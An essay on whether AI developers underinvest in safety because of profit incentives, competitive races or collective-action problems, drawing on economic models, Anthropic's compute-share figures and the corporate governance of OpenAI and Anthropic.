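# Do market incentives alone explain underinvestment in AI safety? The collective-action case for regulation

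## What does it mean to say that too little is invested in AI safety?

AI safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time that go into making AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers research on why models misbehave, tests for dangerous abilities before a release, and monitoring afterwards. Delaying a release also counts, because a company that holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing gives up two months of revenue from it. Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples.

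Many people who build AI models think the industry spends too little on safety and moves too fast, but they disagree about why. Some blame shareholder pressure, meaning that the law, pay, funding needs or the threat of replacement pushes managers to raise the company's value for its owners. Others blame a race that no company or country can leave without giving a rival the lead. A company could in principle remove shareholder pressure on its own by changing who owns or controls it, but it would still face the same rivals.

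### Too little compared with what?

"Too little" needs a benchmark, and people who argue about AI safety use at least three, often without saying which.

One benchmark is what a company's owners would want spent on safety if they cared only about the value of their holding. That amount is well above zero, because a company whose model leaks customers' data or breaks into a stranger's servers faces lawsuits and loses contracts. A rule of thumb for the upper limit comes from information security. Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it guards against, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves). The limit depends on whose losses are counted. If a model's expected damage in a year is $100 million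 to its developer and $900 million to everybody else, the limit is $37 million for the owners but $370 million for someone who counts all the damage.

The developers' joint benchmark is the level of safety investment they would choose together if they could make an enforceable agreement. A company deciding alone worries that another month of testing will lose it customers. Most of that worry disappears in a joint decision, because the customers one developer loses are customers another gains. The joint benchmark will usually be higher than the owners' benchmark, but it can be lower where buyers pay extra for a safer product. In that case competition raises safety, and a cartel could agree to reduce it.

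The social benchmark takes everyone into account, including the outsiders who bear the damage and the people who would gain from faster progress, such as patients waiting for a drug. Safety work can delay those gains, so the benchmark is not the maximum possible safety. A developer can invest exactly as much in safety as its owners want and still fall far short of the social benchmark.

### One estimate of the social benchmark

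In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what society should spend, starting from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

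Willingness to pay is only half of the problem, since money spent on a hopeless remedy buys nothing. Jones therefore models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best division,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where $s$ is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, $\delta$ is the risk itself, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for $\eta$, 1% for $\delta$ and 180 for $v$, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%.

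The full calculation gives a much higher figure. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction about a decade from now, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. This would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth the expense because lives are valuable and so many are at stake.

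The baseline estimate is fragile, and Jones assumes a value for the parameter that matters most, the effectiveness of safety spending. He therefore also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, letting effectiveness vary from zero to almost complete. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on safety was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. This spread is more informative than the average because it implies that someone who knows very little about whether safety research works should still think society probably ought to spend a lot, with a real chance that it ought to spend nothing.

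None of this depends on concern for the distant future. Jones gives future generations no weight in the baseline, and counting just one future generation the size of today's population raises the answer from 15.8% to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more government spending against catastrophes.

### What developers spend now

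Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world GDP, according to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget. Figures from inside the companies are rare. The best recent one comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

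*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, the 6% for safety would be about $600 million a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. Ten companies spending at that rate would together spend about $24 billion a year on safety computing, which is less than a tenth of 1% of US GDP (1% is roughly $290 billion).

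The 6% figure is still a poor measure of effort. It covers a single week. It also rests on best-effort labels, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not normally keep accounts by type of work, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Safety research also needs less computing power than training a frontier model, a caveat that Anthropic itself gave and IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts draws a salary but uses very few chips. The figure also leaves out delayed releases, and Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share offering, which Gan cites, that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up.

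Estimates of safety investment could equally be too high, because some work counts as both safety and capability. Training a model to do what its users mean makes it less likely to go wrong and also easier to sell. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this entanglement, and add that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. A company that wanted to look careful could relabel much of its product work as safety work.

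Researchers can estimate investment in safety without company accounts by counting papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses this method to compare companies' reputations with how much they publish. But companies choose what to publish, so one that releases its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will look devoted to safety. A paper that took a week also counts the same as one that took a year.

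Gan lists two proposed targets that Anthropic's 6% can be compared with. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The comparison is inexact because the percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI's total was a fixed stock of chips that later purchases would far exceed.

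### Too little safety work and too much speed

People often complain both that developers do too little safety work and that AI capability grows too quickly for any amount of safety work to keep up. The remedy for the second problem is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability. A developer can fix either problem without fixing the other.

Gan's model begins with a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. If the company raises safety's share to nearly 15% by taking computing power only from serving customers, safety work almost triples and every new capability still arrives on the same date. If it instead halves its capability research, a period of rapid progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 22, but nothing guarantees that anyone will use the extra four months for safety.

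The amount of safety work greatly affects the risk of catastrophe in this model. Gan borrows a pessimistic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of it. Extra safety work at customers' expense, with most of the effort early on, lowers that chance to 51% without any slowing, which is still very high. If nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, slowing down by shifting computing power away from capability research makes catastrophe more likely in the model, because people live with each dangerous system for longer. The inputs are assumptions, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

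Proposals for pacing AI aim to shrink the share of computing power used for capability research, not necessarily to increase safety spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Much of the freed computing power can therefore go to customers.

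The social benchmark can be defined in the same two ways. Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk of extinction would be acceptable in order to build it. With a 3% discount rate, and on the optimistic assumption that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, they find that society should go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those researchers are anywhere near right, development is much too fast by Growiec and Prettner's standard, however much developers spend on safety. But the answer depends on the assumptions, and Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

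### Why sensible people might all do too little

Economists give two standard reasons why spending on something like safety falls short of what society would choose. The simpler one is unpriced harm (a negative externality), which is damage to outsiders that the developer does not pay for. A company that would bear only $100 million of a $1 billion risk will invest in safety as if the whole risk were $100 million.

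Benefits, like harms, can go unpriced. The extreme case is a public good, which nobody can be shut out of and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A low risk of AI catastrophe also fits the definition. A company that pays to reduce that risk bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each company is tempted to free-ride by letting others pay. Not all safety work is a public good, since a technique that a company keeps to itself mainly protects its own products. And an actor with enough at stake, such as a great power, may find it worthwhile to provide the public good even if everyone else free-rides.

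The other reason is a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but they all end up with a result they like less than another they could have reached. Researchers usually study such problems with a small game. Suppose developers A and B each choose between holding back and racing. The payoffs below are invented. They show the outcomes for A, with higher numbers being better, and B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

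| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only equilibrium, so even a developer that fully understands the situation and wishes it were different will race.

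The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff from racing alone, which is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a reckless winner would face a disaster it caused. A now does best to match whatever B does, so both holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Which one happens depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability $p$, A's expected payoff is $3p$ from holding back and $2p + (1-p)$, or $1+p$, from racing, so A should hold back whenever $p$ is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are $3p$ from holding back and $1+3p$ from racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever $p$ is.

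So it matters a lot which game AI developers are in, because reassurance could be enough in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. Neither game's payoff table includes any harm that racing does to the public, so two developers who both hold back have reached their joint benchmark but perhaps not society's.

### Three candidate causes

These ideas suggest three possible causes of the shortfall: unpriced harm, the commercial race and state rivalry. All three appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. The report notes that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised to invest in research" and other ways of reducing them. Its example is AI-generated sexual imagery of people who never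 consented to it, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victims. It is also unclear how far the courts would make a developer pay, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and many parties share the responsibility.

The commercial race is competition between companies to be first with a more capable model and win profit that rivals lose. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. State rivalry is competition between governments for military, economic or political advantage from AI. Governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting them. This hesitation could fit either game in the table. The assessment presents all of these effects as possibilities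 and does not specify how much of the shortfall each cause accounts for.

The popular division between market incentives and coordination problems does not fit these causes well, because the commercial race is both. The companies are racing for profit, but each might also accept a slower pace if the others did, so people who blame the profit motive and people who blame a failure to coordinate are both right about the race. The size of the prize can even determine which game the companies are playing. If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The other causes are easier to classify, since unpriced harm is a market incentive that exists even without rivals, and state rivalry is a coordination problem that can arise without a market.

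A better way to compare the causes is to remove one, keep the others, and ask whether the shortfall remains. Removing the commercial race means imagining a single developer with no competitors and asking whether it would spend enough on safety. Removing profit means imagining that every developer is a charity or a government laboratory, with rivals as determined as before, and asking whether they would slow down. Nobody can run these experiments on the real industry, but economists can delete a term from a model, and there are partial historical examples, such as companies with unusual owners and weapons programmes that never had shareholders.

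The removal test can mislead when more than one cause is sufficient by itself. A room with two open windows stays cold after someone shuts one of them, even though either window alone is enough to keep it cold. Likewise, if a shortfall remains after profit is removed, profit is not the whole explanation, but it may still be doing harm. The answer also depends on the benchmark. Ending the commercial race might raise safety spending to the level developers would choose together but leave it far below what society would choose, since the people who bear the unpriced harm would still have no say.

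## How much of the shortfall can profit-seeking explain without any race?

Suppose one company builds all of the world's most capable AI models. It has no rival and expects none, its shareholders care only about money, and its managers do what the shareholders want. If this company would still spend far less on safety than society would choose, the profit motive can cause a shortfall without a race.

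### The argument that profit is the root cause

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued that companies maximising profit will keep pushing AI forward and leave the public with risks it never agreed to bear. The argument applies even if founders are not greedy. A developer at a leading AI company told Lovely that the people in charge mostly see profit as a way to raise funds, because they expect AI to make money unnecessary. Their investors still press them for profit. By early 2024, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. Lovely also contrasts the more than $600 billion that corporations invested in AI between 2020 and 2022 with a September 2022 estimate that only 400 people were working full-time on AI safety.

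Later writers have extended the argument to labour and economic growth. According to a Jacobin review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy and stresses how openly AI companies admit that they want to do away with human labour. The workers who lose their jobs are not the companies' customers, so their loss does not lower the companies' revenue. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that people must align the economy with human values before they can align AI. On this view, developers working in an economy geared toward endless growth would train AI to pursue growth too.

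The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* favours markets but agrees with much of this diagnosis. It credits corporate capitalism with making people free and prosperous, and holds that profit and the common good usually line up. But it also argues that companies pay for the damage they do to outsiders only when forced to, and that investors will sack a chief executive they consider too cautious. Its main remedy is liability, which would put the investors' own money at risk. So a person can accept the profit explanation without wanting to replace capitalism.

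However, much of the evidence in these pieces concerns rivals. Google released its chatbot Bard over staff objections after Microsoft launched a search engine powered by OpenAI, and a Google researcher told Lovely that big companies treat safety as a distraction because they are rushing to win market share. Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubts that intentions matter much under such intense competition. The Financial Times column likewise predicts that investors' demands will set off an arms race. A company with no rival would not face this pressure, which leaves only unpriced harm as a reason for a monopoly to underinvest in safety.

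### Is capitalism the wrong thing to blame?

The usual reply is that countries without shareholders have been careless with dangerous technology too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. China's government steers much of the country's AI investment for reasons of security and growth, which would remain if it abolished private companies. Even one of Lovely's interviewees, Deger Turan, described existential risk as a failure to coordinate. Turan is president of the AI Objectives Institute, which studies both capitalism and AI as systems that pursue the wrong goals.

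The Soviet examples show that recklessness does not require profit, but profit may still make it worse. Private ownership probably speeds up AI development, because an investor who buys chips keeps the return, while an official who orders them for a state plan gets only a tiny share of the country's gain. A government also has some reason to care about an accident that hurts its own citizens, most of whom are outsiders to a company, though Chernobyl suggests that this reason can be weak.

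A bigger difficulty with blaming capitalism is that the term also covers industries without a race to cut safety. Drug companies seek profit and gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make companies in established industries pay for more of their safety failures. If they are right, the profit motive can make companies careful or careless, depending on which harms cost them money.

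### Three ordinary reasons to sell a safe product

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe three incentives that apply to almost any business. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse to buy it, and a company that causes accidents loses its reputation. Liability law lets injured people sue. Regulation sets standards in advance and punishes companies that break them.

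In an ideal market, where everyone knew the expected harm and the company paid for all of it, these incentives would lead a profit-seeking company to spend exactly what society would choose. Askell and colleagues argue that in a real market, a company guaranteed to be first would invest in safety only as far as the three incentives reward it. They assume companies are driven by profit alone because this is a kind of worst case, though they recognize that the people who run, work for and invest in companies often care what the products do to others.

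A developer with no rivals can delay a release for testing without losing customers to a competitor. But its customers have no alternative supplier, so they can punish a dangerous product only by doing without. Askell and colleagues therefore expect that a company able to keep all competitors out would have weaker market incentives for safety, though it would still have some.

All three incentives work badly when the harm is rare. A developer whose models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. Halving the risk raises that to about 95%. Customers could hardly tell from the record whether the developer had reduced the risk, so they would not pay more for the extra safety. They cannot inspect the product either. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate, and add that neural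 networks' decisions are notoriously hard to explain. The developer itself may be overconfident, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk may set rules that are too strict or too lax. Waiting for accidents to reveal the danger is tolerable with a faulty kettle, but very bad when the disaster cannot be undone.

Liability also depends on tracing the harm to somebody. Suppose that large amounts of AI-written text make people trust online sources less. The loss would be spread over millions of people, none of whom could prove in court how much a particular company owes them. If there were only one developer, it would at least be clear whose model wrote the text, but the businesses and people who used the model would still share the responsibility.

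When a product endangers people who are not customers, market pressure to make it safe depends on whether the buyer shares the danger. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can kill drivers as well as pedestrians, so a driver who insists on good brakes protects both. By contrast, courts buy software that estimates whether an accused person will reoffend, but the accused suffers from its errors. The problem is worse with AI models that help criminals, because the customer wants the dangerous feature. Microsoft recognised a similar problem with facial recognition and called for regulation that would make every company invest in safeguards. Future generations also cannot put pressure on a company by boycotting or suing it.

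Regulation could in principle cover all of these cases, because it does not depend on the victim buying the product or suing. But Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019 and warned that AI companies can move fairly easily to countries with looser rules.

### When the damage exceeds what the company is worth

Even a perfect court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders, and the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of the resulting incentives in 1986. Askell and colleagues have the same worry about AI, and expect a company to give catastrophes too little weight if its ability to pay caps how much it can lose from one.

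The amount that a company's owners should expect to lose through liability each year is roughly

$$p \times q \times \min(D, W)$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a disaster, $q$ is the chance that the courts hold the company responsible, $D$ is the damage and $W$ is what the company is worth. The loss that society should expect is $p \times D$. Difficulty in tracing the harm lowers $q$. The judgment-proof problem concerns the last term, and it remains even if $q$ is 1.

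Suppose a company is worth $400 billion and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. Everyone knows the risk, and the courts always hold the company responsible. In a disaster, the owners would lose the whole company but nothing more, so their expected loss is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion a year. Society's expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year.

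Now an engineer proposes a safety measure that would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The owners' expected loss would fall by $2 billion a year and society's by $25 billion. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, society would gain a net $15 billion a year, but the owners would be $8 billion a year worse off. The company therefore doesn't adopt it, even though nobody involved is ignorant or malicious and no rival is catching up.

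The cap also distorts the kind of safety that the company buys. An emergency system that shuts down a runaway model sooner might halve the damage from a disaster while leaving the chance of one at 1%. Reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion is worth $25 billion a year to society but nothing to the owners, because they lose everything in either case. For the same reason, their calculation would not change if the possible damage were $50 trillion.

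This problem does not arise with smaller accidents. If the worst possible accident caused $1 billion of damage, the company could pay in full, and with perfect courts it would value precautions exactly as society does. A richer company would also have more reason to prevent large accidents. In the example, the $10 billion measure pays for itself once the company is worth more than $2 trillion. A monopoly is probably worth more than any one of several competitors, so having no rivals could make its owners more careful.

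Insurance is only a partial remedy. An insurer can insist on precautions, but it pays only up to the policy limit, and Askell and colleagues note that the harm from AI may be too large for any insurer to cover. Owners also have little reason to buy insurance against damages they would never have to pay. Liability also depends on working courts. If a sudden leap in capability gave one company power over everyone else, courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it.

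### What the market does about everyday errors

When companies bear the losses from a harm, theory is more encouraging. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which a single provider supplies a large language model to several competing businesses. The provider has no rival, so this setup is close to the thought experiment of a lone developer. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies save money by using a chatbot to serve customers, but the chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

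The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for access, and decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies choose how much to sell. Accidents increase in proportion to use, so an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model and $b$ is the extra cost of accidents if nobody does any additional safety training. The amounts of safety data used by the agency and the provider are $k$ and $n$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly more data reduces accidents, and $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that the provider's general data helps an agency less than data from its own business.

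An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the other agencies. This is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, because another agency loses what it wins. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than the agencies would choose if they wanted to maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's equations, an agency's own benefit from cutting its costs exceeds the industry's benefit by a factor of

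$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the number of agencies and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies, $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the factor is about 2.3, and each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit. Competition here pushes safety above the joint benchmark.

With the same numbers, the agencies still provide slightly less safety than would be best for businesses and customers together, and that measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. As long as the agencies do some training of their own, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's level of safety by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

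The provider has a weaker incentive. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing when an accident happens and benefits from safety only because agencies will pay more for access to a safer chatbot. The provider pays for training before it negotiates the fees, and each agency keeps part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $60 million and be worth $10 million to each of ten agencies. If the provider can capture half of the benefit, it would earn $50 million, less than the training would cost, so it does not do the training even though the agencies would gain $100 million in total. The agencies would be willing to share the cost, but they negotiate fees separately and have no way to arrange it. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, and it arises even with only one developer in the market.

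The size of the gap depends on the bargaining between the provider and the agencies. If they are equally strong, the provider charges a flat subscription, and $\rho$ is 0.5, then the equations imply that the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. This holds when the agencies still do some training themselves, in which case they make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe but at a higher cost. When the provider does all the training, its shortfall lowers safety directly. But competition between the agencies also raises what they will pay for a safer model, and if that competition is fierce enough, the provider can do more training than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

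Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He assumes that accidents are frequent enough to increase steadily with use, that more safety data reduces them smoothly, and that the businesses pay for them. None of these assumptions holds for a single disaster that bankrupts everyone responsible. The result is good evidence that competition can improve a travel chatbot, but we can't infer from it whether anyone would pay to stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon.

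### What a lone developer would pay for

Some people think the market will prevent dangerous AI because nobody wants to use a machine that doesn't follow instructions. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, said in a public debate about extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives an economic version of this argument. If developers cannot get AI systems to reliably do what people want, deploying them on a large scale may not be in any private actor's interest, however impressive they look in the laboratory. One of the paper's examples is that chatbots tend to cite papers that do not exist.

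When a model invents references, customers who check them will notice, and a developer that fixes the problem can charge more. A profit-seeking developer with no rivals would therefore pay for accuracy, for protecting its customers' data and for models that follow instructions. It would probably spend somewhat too little on these, because its customers could not switch to a rival and would receive some of the benefits themselves.

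The argument fails for dangers that customers do not meet in daily use. A model can follow instructions perfectly while helping someone attack a hospital, or work so well for ten years that everybody depends on it and then fail everywhere at once. Here the shortfall can be very large. In the example of the $400 billion company, the owners value the safety measure at only 8% of what it is worth to society, which is the company's value divided by the damage. So profit-seeking without a race could explain most of the shortfall in protection against catastrophes, but much less of any shortfall in everyday reliability.

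The exception is a catastrophe that killed everybody, since even a selfish owner has some reason to guard against a disaster that would kill him too. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about disasters that hit a company along with the rest of the population, and add that the company could still give them too little weight. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, removing half a percentage point of risk is worth $50,000 to one person. That comes to $500 million for 10,000 owners and senior staff, and $17 trillion for 340 million Americans. Very rich owners might pay far more than $50,000 each. If all 10,000 people in the first group would pay a hundred times as much, their total would be $50 billion, and they would buy the $10 billion measure for purely selfish reasons.

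But owners may underestimate the risk, or expect AI to make them richer and healthier if it goes well. A few may not mind the outcome. Lovely reports that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense." Fear for their own lives also gives owners no reason to protect other people from a disaster they expect to survive themselves. A selfish owner has the least reason to prevent a disaster that is large enough to bankrupt the company but happens to other people, such as the collapse of a distant country's power grid.

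## Does it help if a company does not answer only to shareholders?

Two of the leading developers have tried to weaken shareholder pressure. OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic gave an independent trust the power to choose most of its directors. If shareholder pressure were the main cause of underinvestment in safety, these companies should be much more cautious than ordinary ones, and should have stayed cautious as they grew.

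### What directors owe shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, like most large American corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty to it and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide and must not enrich themselves at the company's expense. The courts leave directors a lot of room, even though people often describe these duties as a duty to maximise profit. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Suppose a board delays a model by two months because its testers are worried, and the company loses $500 million in sales. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, because the directors could answer that a scandal would have cost more.

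The law is stricter when somebody offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports the example Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors also face legal trouble if they openly put something else ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because the founders were using it to protect the site's public-spirited culture.

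A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people the company affects. Such a board would have had much more freedom to turn Musk down. But this legal form mostly protects directors who want to favour the public, and does little to make other directors do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the business judgment rule also protects directors' decisions about how to balance these interests, and that outsiders have no right to sue over them.

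Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). At that valuation, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, so the listing made it far easier for a shareholder to bring a case, because $2 million in shares is now enough. However, people who bought the shares as an investment have little reason to complain that the company is making too much money.

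The legal duty is therefore a weak explanation for skimping on safety. Shareholders have more influence through their votes, managers' pay in shares, and their freedom to refuse further funding, none of which a benefit charter changes.

### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only a director or the state attorney general could sue to enforce them. But donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and give it to staff. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and they agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. The cap was very loose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that, at the maximum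 multiple, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion from its $13 billion before the cap took effect.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. One of them, Helen Toner, later said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

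The board had full legal authority to do what it did, and no shareholder could outvote it. It lost because it could not run the company without the staff, whom Microsoft was ready to hire. Money was probably one reason for the revolt, since employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the episode is weaker evidence about safety than it looks, because the directors never pointed to a dangerous model and explained very little to the staff. A board that fired the same chief executive for releasing a model that had failed its safety tests might have kept more of its employees.

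Investors later pushed for a more ordinary structure. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025, the attorneys general allowed OpenAI to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The restructuring removed the profit cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares.

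The attorneys general attached conditions that go beyond the law on benefit corporations:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

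The second condition matters most in principle, because it removes the freedom other benefit corporations have to weigh safety against profit. But the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors, so the people meant to supervise the company largely supervise themselves. The conditions also may not last. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

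Musk, who helped fund the original nonprofit and now owns a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's mission. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) uses the case to show how people argue about the future of AI in terms of corporate and charity law. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending, and the company completed it seven months later. Charities seldom face a challenger with as much money and motivation as Musk, and even he had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI down.

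OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI said it would not list its shares that year while it continued its safety efforts.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Morley and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special share with no claim on profits and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

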